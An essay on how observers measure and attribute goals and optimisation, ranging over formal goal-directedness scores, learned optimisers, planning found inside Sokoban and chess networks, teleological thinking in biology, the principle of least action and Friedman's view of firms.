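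The mouse that always turns left needs a test of this kind too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system gets the maximum score for goal-directedness with respect to its own actions if the observer allows enough utility functions, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very informative. They recommend looking only at the results of a system's actions. This doesn't help in the corridor, because turning left and ending up on the left are the same thing there. But if the right-hand tunnel curved round to the left, a mouse that wanted to be on the left would take it, unlike one that merely turned left.

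MacDermott and colleagues also admit that the score describes behaviour only in the situations where the observer measured it. Two almost identical mice can get very different scores if different first steps take them into different parts of the maze. They suggest that real goals may keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, while spurious ones stop, but leave this to future work.

### How many goals fit one system

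All these scores depend on which goals the observer considers. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) examines what happens when an observer can attribute to a system any goal and any beliefs about its environment. It assumes the observer already knows how the system would respond to every series of inputs. An interpretation consists of an imaginary environment and a success signal that the system can't see. The interpretation is valid if no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

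Every system has at least one valid interpretation, because an objective can make all behaviour equally good. This happens, for example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, or if the reward is constant, as it was for the mouse in the three-room maze.

A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour be the only optimal behaviour under the interpretation. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can find such an interpretation for every deterministic system but for no random one; the full proofs are in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025). Suppose a mouse tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for always going left and always going right, so if tossing a coin is optimal, the other two policies must be optimal too. For a deterministic mouse, the observer can imagine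 an environment in which any departure from what the mouse does makes success permanently impossible.

Many other interpretations are usually possible, and they can differ widely, because the observer can vary the beliefs as well as the goal. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want the cheese and believe the cheese is at the other end. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually assume they know the environment, which rules out many such interpretations, but the rewards they infer are still not unique.

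Beliefs and goals can also be hard to separate when the goal is to succeed once. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first move but can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success, and if it failed, action B would bring its first. Since only one success matters, it should choose B. An observer might conclude that the agent believes it has probably failed, but the agent would choose B even if it knew it had probably succeeded. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes's rule as long as the update assumes that the agent has not yet succeeded.

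The 2025 paper argues that these results cast doubt on whether observers can distinguish agents from non-agents by Orseau and colleagues' method. The results do show that nobody can rule out agency by arguing that no goal fits the behaviour. But the method considers how probable each goal was beforehand as well as whether it fits. An interpretation under which every departure from the system's actual behaviour is fatal is no shorter than a plain description of that behaviour, so an observer who prefers short descriptions has no reason to adopt it.

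McGregor and colleagues concede that explaining a real agent in this way would rarely, if ever, be useful, and that their framework doesn't yet determine which interpretations are better than others. They suspect that the solution involves limits on what real agents can remember and compute. One of their examples is the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory. In a simple version, a driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best policy is to turn off at each exit with probability one half, which succeeds a quarter of the time. For a driver with no memory, a random policy can be the only optimal one. An observer could therefore infer different goals from the same behaviour, depending on what they assume about the driver's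 memory.

### Whether the scores are objective

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to make four choices, which together form a "reference frame", before deciding whether something is an agent. One is where to draw the system's boundary. If someone is feeling their way with a stick, the stick could be part of the person or part of the surroundings. Another is what counts as the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, most people would say the movement came from the ball, but Abel and colleagues argue that such judgements depend on which causes the observer includes in the model. The other two are what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. A thermostat adapts if responding to the temperature is enough, but not if adapting requires changing its rule.

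They conclude that no measurement of agency is independent of a frame. This seems right, but a measurement that depends on a frame can still be correct or incorrect within it. A passenger sitting on a train may be travelling at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and 0 relative to the carriage, but it would be wrong to say that her speed relative to the track is 50. Similarly, observers who agree on the mouse, the corridor and the utility of the cheese should all get a score of 0.19.

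This reply is limited, because a correct score can still be uninteresting. For example, the mouse that always turns left does score 0.69 for being on the left. An observer who tries enough frames will probably find one in which a given system looks like an agent. As with utility functions, the remedy is to choose the frame in advance and test it on new cases.

Two different descriptions may both predict well. Dennett imagined two people betting on the next dot in a noisy picture. One uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern that also predicts some of the noise, and both make money. He thought that two interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires could likewise be equally successful in the long run and yet disagree about what she would do on an important occasion, with no deeper fact to settle which was correct. But he didn't think every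 interpretation was acceptable, since some need increasingly far-fetched excuses for their failures, and he noted that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers find.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments use variations on the example of the mouse and the cheese. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good at finding it, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. They object that this makes the mouse goal-directed towards something it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all mice in this maze are equally goal-directed towards cheese. This is true, but it only means that the maze provides no evidence about any of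 them. An observer would have to add cheese to find out whether a mouse likes it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. The mouse scores 0 for ending up in the hole. But if the observer also records which side it enters from, a mouse that always enters from the left can score 0.69 for doing so. Rajcic and Søgaard take the example to show that the answer depends on how the observer models the situation. However, "it wants to be in the hole" and "it wants to enter from the left" are different claims about the mouse, so their different scores are unsurprising.

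Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or the cheese now rather than later. An observer can always add a condition to a goal to get a slightly different one, and may not have seen any behaviour that distinguishes the two. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues gives an example. They computed optimal policies on a grid with a cliff and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. As the target grew, the policies scored lower for reaching it, because more policies could reach it. But their best score for any goal stayed high, because they headed for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares alone.

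An experimenter can separate any two of these goals. If someone swaps the cheese for bread and the mouse still runs to it, the mouse was not after cheese alone. But no finite series of experiments can separate all the possible goals, so anyone who claims that something has a goal should say which alternatives they are ruling out. We can test the claim that the mouse is looking for food and not just turning left without knowing which cheese it prefers.

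Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MacDermott's causal diagrams represent a single agent. When two mice compete for the cheese, one that walks away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the observer has to work out what each mouse expects the other to do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical problem for applying the measure outside a simple maze, but it does not show that the mice have no goals.

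Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system and does not reveal an underlying property of the system. They accept that such scores can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear. Dennett would probably have agreed with much of this, since he too tied goals to successful prediction, but he thought the patterns behind successful predictions were real. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study AI systems by watching groups of them in realistic simulations, without first defining or detecting their goals. But predicting what a system will do outside the simulation still requires deciding which features of its behaviour will carry over, and a goal is one way to describe those features.

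## Does anything inside the system compute the objective?

Two programs each take a list of five prices and output a typical price. When the prices are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, both output 12, and they agree on every other evenly spaced list. An observer who has seen only such lists can't tell the programs apart. Someone who reads the code finds that both start from a guess and repeatedly nudge it in whichever direction reduces the total error, a method called gradient descent. But the first program measures error by adding up the squares of the distances between the guess and the prices, while the second adds up the distances themselves. If the last price changes from 14 to 54, the first program outputs 20 and the second still outputs 12.

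Cases like this make the strictest reading of "optimise" attractive. On this reading, a system optimises a function only if it contains a representation of the function and uses it to choose among options. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) likewise defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Both price programs qualify, because the error function is in their code and editing it changes the output. The representation need not be a score for each option, since a program can choose its next step from the slope alone, as the square-root program did.

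Hubinger and colleagues don't count the bottle cap as an optimiser because it runs no search, although its designer ran one. They grant that even a brick arguably has a "behavioural objective", one that an observer could infer from its behaviour, but that objective may explain as little as the function that scored the tea drinker's exact sequence.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, the AI researcher Abram Demski objected that this definition covers only one of two things people call optimisation. In selection, a process can try an option, find out how good it is and discard it. The price programs do this, so their bad early guesses do no harm. In control, the process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile flies along a single path, and each turn affects where it can go next.

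One of Demski's harder cases is a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. All the machines remain available after each pull, as they would in selection, but she wins or loses real money every time, so Demski counts this as control. If she could practise with play money first, the practice would be selection.

The distinction affects how an observer can use Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. A selection process has a known set of options, but the missile flies only one path, so the observer has to decide which other paths it might have flown.

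A chess program combines selection and control. Each move it plays affects the real game, but it chooses that move by trying out many others internally, so it meets Hubinger's definition. The missile may not meet it, since Demski suspects that missiles calculate their turns from formulas. If so, a missile could represent its target, and even track it with a simple model of the world, without searching through options. Demski was also unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same system.

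### A bacterium and a population of mice

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It compares the current concentration of certain chemicals with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down it. In 1972 the biochemists Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this kind of comparison in a related bacterium, *Salmonella*, by suddenly raising the concentration everywhere at once. The bacteria swam smoothly for a while, as they would when climbing a gradient, even though there was no gradient to climb.

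The biochemist Julius Adler had already asked whether *E. coli* responds to a chemical's value as food or to the chemical itself. In experiments published in 1969, he put thin tubes of various solutions into liquid containing the bacteria and counted how many swam inside. They gathered in tubes of fucose, a sugar that resembles galactose but that they can't use. Mutants that had lost the ability to use galactose still swam towards it. Some chemicals that the bacteria use readily did not attract them.

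The hypothesis that *E. coli* maximises its food supply therefore fails for fucose, although it may work well where the chemicals that attract the cell are usually nutritious. Someone who knows which molecules its receptors bind can correctly predict its response to fucose. But the cell is still a control process rather than an optimiser in Hubinger's sense, because it never scores several directions and picks the best. It continually compares two concentrations, which affects how soon it tumbles, and it can find out whether a direction is good only by swimming that way.

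Natural selection is nearly the reverse case. Demski counts it as selection, since many variants arise and many die out, but nothing in it represents fitness. Suppose hawks on a dark lava field catch more pale mice than dark ones, and dark fur spreads. A biologist can estimate how many offspring each kind of mouse leaves, but no part of the population calculates this and removes the mice with low scores. By contrast, a programmer who imitates evolution on a computer usually writes a formula for fitness. The program scores each candidate and deletes the worst, so editing the formula changes which candidates survive. Real mice have no such formula, though someone could change which ones survive by removing the hawks.

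Taken literally, Hubinger's definition excludes natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues still use evolution to illustrate a "base optimiser", their term for a process that searches for systems, some of which may themselves be optimisers. They offer this only as an analogy and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

### Changing what an action does

Even when nobody can read a system's code, an experimenter can test whether its behaviour depends on the effects of its actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently, and would do so for that reason. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

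The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time. The two chances swap. If the experimenter keeps the new ice in place for many trials, so that the mouse can learn about the change, a mouse that chooses its direction in order to get the cheese should switch to left, while one with a fixed habit of choosing right will keep choosing right.

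A mouse that switches might want the cheese, or it might just want to be on the right-hand side. She can test which by giving the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese then has no reason to adjust to the ice, but one that wants to be on the right still does.

A thermostat fails this test, although it passes the disturbance test with the open window. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will switch it on when the room is cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because training in a changed environment would have produced different behaviour, while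 the finished system is fixed. If this means that a finished system can never adapt, it is too strong, because a network with fixed weights might still respond to the change if it can take in a description of it.

Adler's work with fucose amounts to a similar experiment on *E. coli*. The bacterium climbs the fucose gradient even though this no longer leads to food. Its descendants might lose the response after many generations surrounded by fucose, so the answer could again depend on whether the experimenter counts the process that produced the bacterium as part of the system.

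Before applying the criterion, the modeller also has to decide which variables to include, and she needs a way to measure each one, set it, and change the rule by which it depends on the others. If she models a mouse looking for cheese but leaves out the cheese, the method will label the mouse's position as its objective. The level of detail also affects how many agents the model contains. Some learning programs have one part that picks actions and another that predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model treats these parts as two agents, one following the predictions and the other trying to make them accurate, while a coarser model treats the whole program as a single agent pursuing reward.

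Kenton and colleagues prove that their method works only under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally, so a slow learner could appear to act out of habit. They also show cases where the method fails, such as when a robot and a human share an objective and it treats all their decisions as those of one agent.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers have begun to look for planning inside trained networks that nobody programmed to plan. One of their test cases is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes on to targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. Networks of this design solve more puzzles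 if they get extra time before the first move. That suggests planning, but other mechanisms might have the same effect.

They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Their predictions also improved when the network had to wait five steps before moving, as they would if the network was refining a plan.

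A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the network's activity. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, both after these edits and after edits that used random patterns of similar size.

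| Layer edited | Player's path | Player's path, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random edits varied a lot from one set of patterns to another, but the averages are far apart in most rows. This is good evidence that the network acts on the plan the probes read.

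Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a network of the same type plans. The network stores future moves in groups of units that they call path channels, each mostly tied to one direction. Its weights extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Wiping 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for wiping the 37 channels that are not path channels.

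Taufeeque and colleagues then used their knowledge of the mechanism to get the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. They reasoned that longer routes needed a stronger push to stay stable, so they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, an adjustment nobody could have worked out from a record of the network's moves.

It is less clear whether the network meets Hubinger's definition. It builds and revises plans, which is a kind of search. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Someone could call that strength a score, but it is very different from the error function in the price programs, which anyone can read and edit.

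### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The program normally combines the network with a separate search through possible moves, but they removed the search and gave the network one position at a time. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were more likely to require looking ahead.

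They altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by moving a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed but the weaker version was hardly affected. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle while replacing its activity for a single square with the activity from the altered puzzle. The third move in a solution is the player's next move after the opponent replies. Replacing the activity for the square where that move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in one of the middle layers, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving aside two squares where they expected a large effect, replacing the activity for the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. A probe could also read the best third move from the network's activity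 with 92 per cent accuracy.

These figures apply to the filtered puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though its probe was much less accurate at that distance. It also found that the importance of future squares depended heavily on the type of puzzle.

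Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner's analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. The paper concluded that preferences the network learned in training override the look-ahead. An observer who found the look-ahead and assumed it always determined the move would therefore make wrong predictions.

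### Probes for goal-directedness in general

The Sokoban and chess studies depended on knowing what a plan in each game would look like. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness without knowing the goal. They reasoned that a system has to look further ahead if it gets rewards in only a few situations, so they treated sparse reward as a sign of goal-directedness.

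To apply this to language models, Xu and Rivera further trained copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on one random token in each text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their internal activity. When they tested it on models trained on a different set of maths problems, it rated the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then those with feedback on every token.

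This evidence, which Xu and Rivera call preliminary, suggests that the amount of feedback leaves a recognisable trace in a model. But a model could acquire a goal from feedback on every token, or fail to acquire one from feedback on a single token, so the trace may have nothing to do with goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to such probes because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a second classifier to try to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a reason for caution when probing unfamiliar systems, but it doesn't directly test Xu and Rivera's method, which used the models' activity rather than their raw weights. It also doesn't show that every search for internal plans will fail. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures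 in four more Sokoban networks they had trained separately, although all of them had the same design.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. This seems to me a reason to study what the mouse represents internally, since someone who knew that could predict that it would also run to a lemon.

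### What the strict reading leaves out

A definition that requires internal search excludes thermostats, plants, *E. coli* and natural selection, and perhaps guided missiles. Excluding thermostats matters little, because their few responses are easy to list. Plants are a more serious omission. Demski describes them as very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings with no apparent representation of a target. An AI system like that could push the world strongly in a harmful direction without comparing plans, and a safety researcher who looked only for internal search would miss it.

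The strict reading also leaves out habits. Suppose a commuter compared five routes to work when he took the job, chose the fastest, and has driven it without thinking ever since. He was optimising his journey time when he chose the route, but on this reading he no longer is. The distinction is useful here because it leads to different predictions if a new road opens. A commuter who still compares routes should try the new road once he hears it is faster, while one who drives out of habit may ignore it for months.

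An internal search doesn't guarantee results either. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* pointed out that a search relies on the system's model of the world, so a system with a bad enough model may optimise nothing outside itself. If the commuter compares routes on an out-of-date map, he may pick a road that has since closed. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

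## What people wrongly infer from talk of goals

Some male mice carry a gene variant called the t-allele. A male with one t copy and one ordinary copy should pass each to half his sperm, but 85 to 95 per cent of his sperm carry the t-allele. Males with two t copies are sterile. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, describes how the variant spreads until a significant number of males can't breed.

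An observer who claimed that selection was maximising copies of the t-allele would predict its early spread well. But people tend to infer more from such a claim. They may suppose that the process foresees its results, that those results are desirable, that the system's parts share the goal, and that the system would find another route if someone blocked the present one. None of this follows from the claim, and none of it is true of the t-allele. The t-allele keeps spreading even though it makes more and more males sterile, which is bad for the mice. The ordinary copies of the gene lose out because they reach so few of the sperm. If a mutation restored equal shares of the sperm, another way of spreading the t-allele might arise by chance, but no part of the process would search for one.

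In *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, shadow made two of these inferences: that talk of optimisation implies some objectives are more desirable than others, and that an optimal solution should prevent trouble instead of correcting it. Shadow asked what bush fires and oil spills optimise. Tim Tyler had claimed that the world maximises entropy, which a forest fire produces very quickly, and his claim could be true even if nobody wanted the fire. Shadow's question would be a fair one for someone who thinks the living world maximises ecological stability.

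Another participant admitted that the forum was coming close to teleological language, which explains things by the ends they serve, but thought its members were in no danger of being misled by it. Psychologists have found that even scientists are strongly tempted to explain things this way.

### Shapes, trees and chatbots

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others all saw living things, usually people, and 19 of them told a connected story, such as one about two men fighting over a girl.

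Heider and Simmel asked another 36 students to interpret the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. A further 44 students saw the film backwards, and all but two still interpreted the movements as human actions, but their stories varied much more. The large triangle was a prisoner in one story and a father in another. So people readily see goals even in movements that nobody designed to tell a story.

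The students were not necessarily wrong to use such language. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the large triangle "chases" the other shapes, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. But the word could mislead someone into expecting the triangle to look for another way in if the flap stuck, when it only went where the experimenters put it.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston tested whether physical scientists, whose work should have taught them to avoid explanations of this kind, still accept them. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), they asked scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false, including the false explanation that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Scientists who had only about three seconds for each answer accepted more of the unwarranted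 explanations than those with unlimited time, although they remained accurate on control questions. Scientists accepted fewer than undergraduates or members of the public did, but a second experiment found no difference between scientists and humanities scholars. This suggests that a long education reduces the tendency but that specialising in science doesn't reduce it further.

The scientists' hurried answers may not show what they believe. Trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it, so someone with three seconds to answer might recognise two true statements and not have time to check whether "so that" correctly links them.

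People also attribute minds to chatbots. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience. About two-thirds thought it might have some, and people who used it more often gave higher ratings. The survey can't show whether using ChatGPT caused the higher ratings. Experience is also separate from goals, because a system could pursue a goal consistently without feeling anything.

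### Animals that were expected to restrain themselves

In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. He reasoned that groups that used up their food would die out, while groups whose members showed restraint would survive. Sinervo lists two objections that George Williams and other biologists raised. One is that an animal that bred freely in a restrained group would leave more young than the others, so its descendants would take over. The other is that individuals reproduce much faster than groups die out, so selection among individuals usually acts first. According to Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection*, Williams accepted that group selection was possible but concluded that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist."

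If Wynne-Edwards was right, animals should often raise fewer young than they could. Swifts usually lay only two or three eggs, but this doesn't show that they are holding back. When the ornithologist Christopher Perrins added chicks to some nests to make broods of four, fewer chicks survived per nest than in broods of three. So a pair that stops at three may be raising as many young as it can, whatever the effect on the group.

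The biologist Michael Wade then created conditions in which group selection ought to work. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), he started populations of flour beetles with 16 adults each and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he used the smallest populations to found the next set, and in another he used the largest. In a control series, each population founded its own successor, so selection could act only on individuals within it.

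After nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. The control populations fell from over 200 adults to about 50.

Wade attributed the differences in size between his beetle populations partly to cannibalism, but also to changes in fecundity (the number of eggs laid), development time and body weight. In the popular version of this story, the beetles in the small populations ate each other's eggs and larvae instead of restraining their breeding. But if fecundity contributed, those beetles presumably laid fewer eggs, which is closer to what Wynne-Edwards expected than the popular version suggests.

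The popular version also leaves out the control populations, which shrank by about three-quarters even though Wade was not selecting for small populations. He attributed this to selection among individuals. A beetle that eats eggs gets a meal and removes some of its own offspring's competitors, so cannibalism can spread without any group selection. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures* cites signs that selection for large populations was working against selection within them. Sinervo's lecture notes make a different mistake by describing Wade as choosing groups that maintained a high output when crowded, and therefore as selecting for self-limitation.

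Wade's experiment is evidence that group selection can work, but it also shows why Wynne-Edwards's inference was unsafe. Someone who knew that Wade was selecting for small populations could have predicted from that alone that the populations would shrink, but not whether the beetles would lay fewer eggs, develop more slowly or eat more larvae. People who expected restraint were picking the method they would have preferred.

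The t-allele may be an example of group selection in the wild. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that its frequency should reach 70 per cent, but in real populations it was 36 per cent. Sinervo's explanation is that mice live in small groups, usually with two males. If both males are sterile, the group dies out and its t-alleles disappear.

Biologists still disagree about how often this happens. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* explains that group selection is most effective when groups are small, their members are closely related and few animals move between them. Most biologists think such conditions are rare. But Indiana University's *IU biologist’s landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) reports that a review Wade co-wrote found 280 studies documenting selection at more than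 one level. The reviewers acknowledged that some studies finding no group effect probably went unpublished.

One series of studies in the review shows that a group's interests can differ from those of its members. William Muir, an animal scientist, bred hens from the most productive cages instead of from the most productive individual hens. By the sixth generation, deaths from aggressive pecking had fallen from 68 per cent to under 9 per cent, and egg production had more than doubled. A hen may lay well partly because she bullies her neighbours, so a cage of the best individual layers may not produce the most eggs.

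### Least action

Physicists can predict motion and electric currents from an objective function, even though nothing involved has a goal. The French mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed in 1744 that nature always uses the least possible "action", which he calculated for a moving body by multiplying its mass, speed and distance travelled. He later presented this economy as evidence of a wise creator. In *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, Tyler cited the principle of least action to support his claim that the whole world is an optimisation process.

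Physicists now usually define action differently. At each moment they subtract an object's potential energy from its kinetic energy, and then add up the results over the whole journey. Suppose someone throws a 1-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. If gravity accelerates it downwards at 10 metres per second squared, it rises 5 metres and its action is about −33.3 joule-seconds. The real path has the least action. If the ball had followed a path of the same shape but risen 4 or 6 metres in the two seconds, its action would have been −32, and if it had stayed in the hand, 0.

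The ball doesn't have to compare these paths. Divide its flight into short steps of length h, and let a, b and c be its heights at three successive moments. With a and c fixed, the value of b that gives the least action satisfies

(a − 2b + c)/h² = −10

The left-hand side is the ball's acceleration. So the rule about the whole path is equivalent to a rule about each moment, which is that the ball accelerates downwards at 10 metres per second squared. A ball that follows this rule will take the path of least action without any information about where it is going.

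The principle only seems to involve foresight because the physicist starts the calculation with the ball's destination. If a net catches the ball after a second and a half, the ball's flight until then is exactly the same as it would have been without the net. If the ball hits a ceiling at 4 metres, it bounces down and reaches the hand early, rather than taking another path that would get it there at two seconds.

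The action isn't always the least possible, either. Imagine a weight at rest on a spring that would take two seconds to bounce up and down once. If we measure potential energy from the resting position, the weight's action is 0. Suppose it instead drifted a little way upwards and came back. If the trip took half a second, the weight would move quickly, and its kinetic energy would make the action positive. If the trip took two seconds, the weight would move slowly and have less kinetic energy on average than potential energy, so the action would be negative. The weight stays at rest even over those two seconds, when drifting would have less action.

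Physicists say that the action of the real path is stationary, meaning that a very small change to the path barely changes the action. This principle is explanatory, but it does not support Maupertuis's idea that nature is thrifty.

### When talk of goals is useful

When a biologist says that mice on a lava field have dark fur so that hawks will miss them, this is usually short for a causal explanation, that dark mice survived more often and passed on their fur colour. The short version does no harm if the biologist could give the long one. But the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe is not short for a similar explanation, because trees did not spread by helping animals breathe.

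Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, used the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains a trait even though nobody has it in mind. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. This gives it more food, and earlier cuckoos that did the same left more descendants, but the chick doesn't have to understand any of this.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent with goals and treating natural selection as an agent that chooses between designs. He is more sympathetic to the first, provided the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits work together towards a single overall goal. A mouse's eyes, legs and fur generally do, but a male mouse with the t-allele has less unity of purpose because one of his genes spreads at the expense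 of his fertile descendants. A biologist who follows Okasha therefore has to check that an organism's parts share a goal before attributing that goal to the whole organism.

It is also a mistake to refuse to attribute goals when attributing them would improve predictions. Some psychologists in the early twentieth century thought that a rat learned a maze as a chain of muscle movements, with each movement triggering the next. In 1930 D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a flooded maze and then put in a floor so that they could run. The rats made few mistakes, although they were now moving quite differently. Someone who thought the rats were trying to reach the food would have expected this, unlike someone who thought they had learned a series of swimming strokes.

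In 1946 Edward Tolman and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. The most popular new path, which about a third of the rats chose, led almost straight to where the food had been. But a lamp hung near the food, so the rats may have been heading for the light. The experimenters could have distinguished the two goals by moving the lamp.

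## Markets: many maximisers, and what the whole maximises

An expert billiard player usually can't write down the equations for how balls roll and rebound. In 1953 the American economist Milton Friedman argued that we could still predict his shots very well by supposing that he had solved them. Friedman likewise argued that firms behave as if they knew their costs and their customers' demand exactly and chose the output with the greatest expected profit. He thought that asking managers how they set prices was a poor test of this claim, like testing a theory of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

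Treating a firm as if it maximises profit lets us predict how it will behave. Suppose a government takes a fifth of every firm's profits. The output that brought the most profit before the tax still brings the most after it, so a firm that maximises profit should keep its output and prices the same. A firm that wants a fixed sum after tax, and charges just enough to get it, should raise its prices.

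Friedman trusted the billiard hypothesis because a player who couldn't somehow match the results of the equations would not be an expert. If "expert" means someone who makes such shots, this is true by definition. We could learn more only from shots we hadn't used to judge him, such as his first few on a table with livelier cushions. A player who used the equations would adjust as soon as he knew how lively the cushions were, but one who relied on practice would probably miss a few.

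### Selection among firms

Friedman had a further reason in the case of firms. A manager may decide by habit or even by chance, but if the decisions happen to be close to the most profitable ones, the firm will prosper and expand. Otherwise it will lose money and can continue only if outsiders keep funding it.

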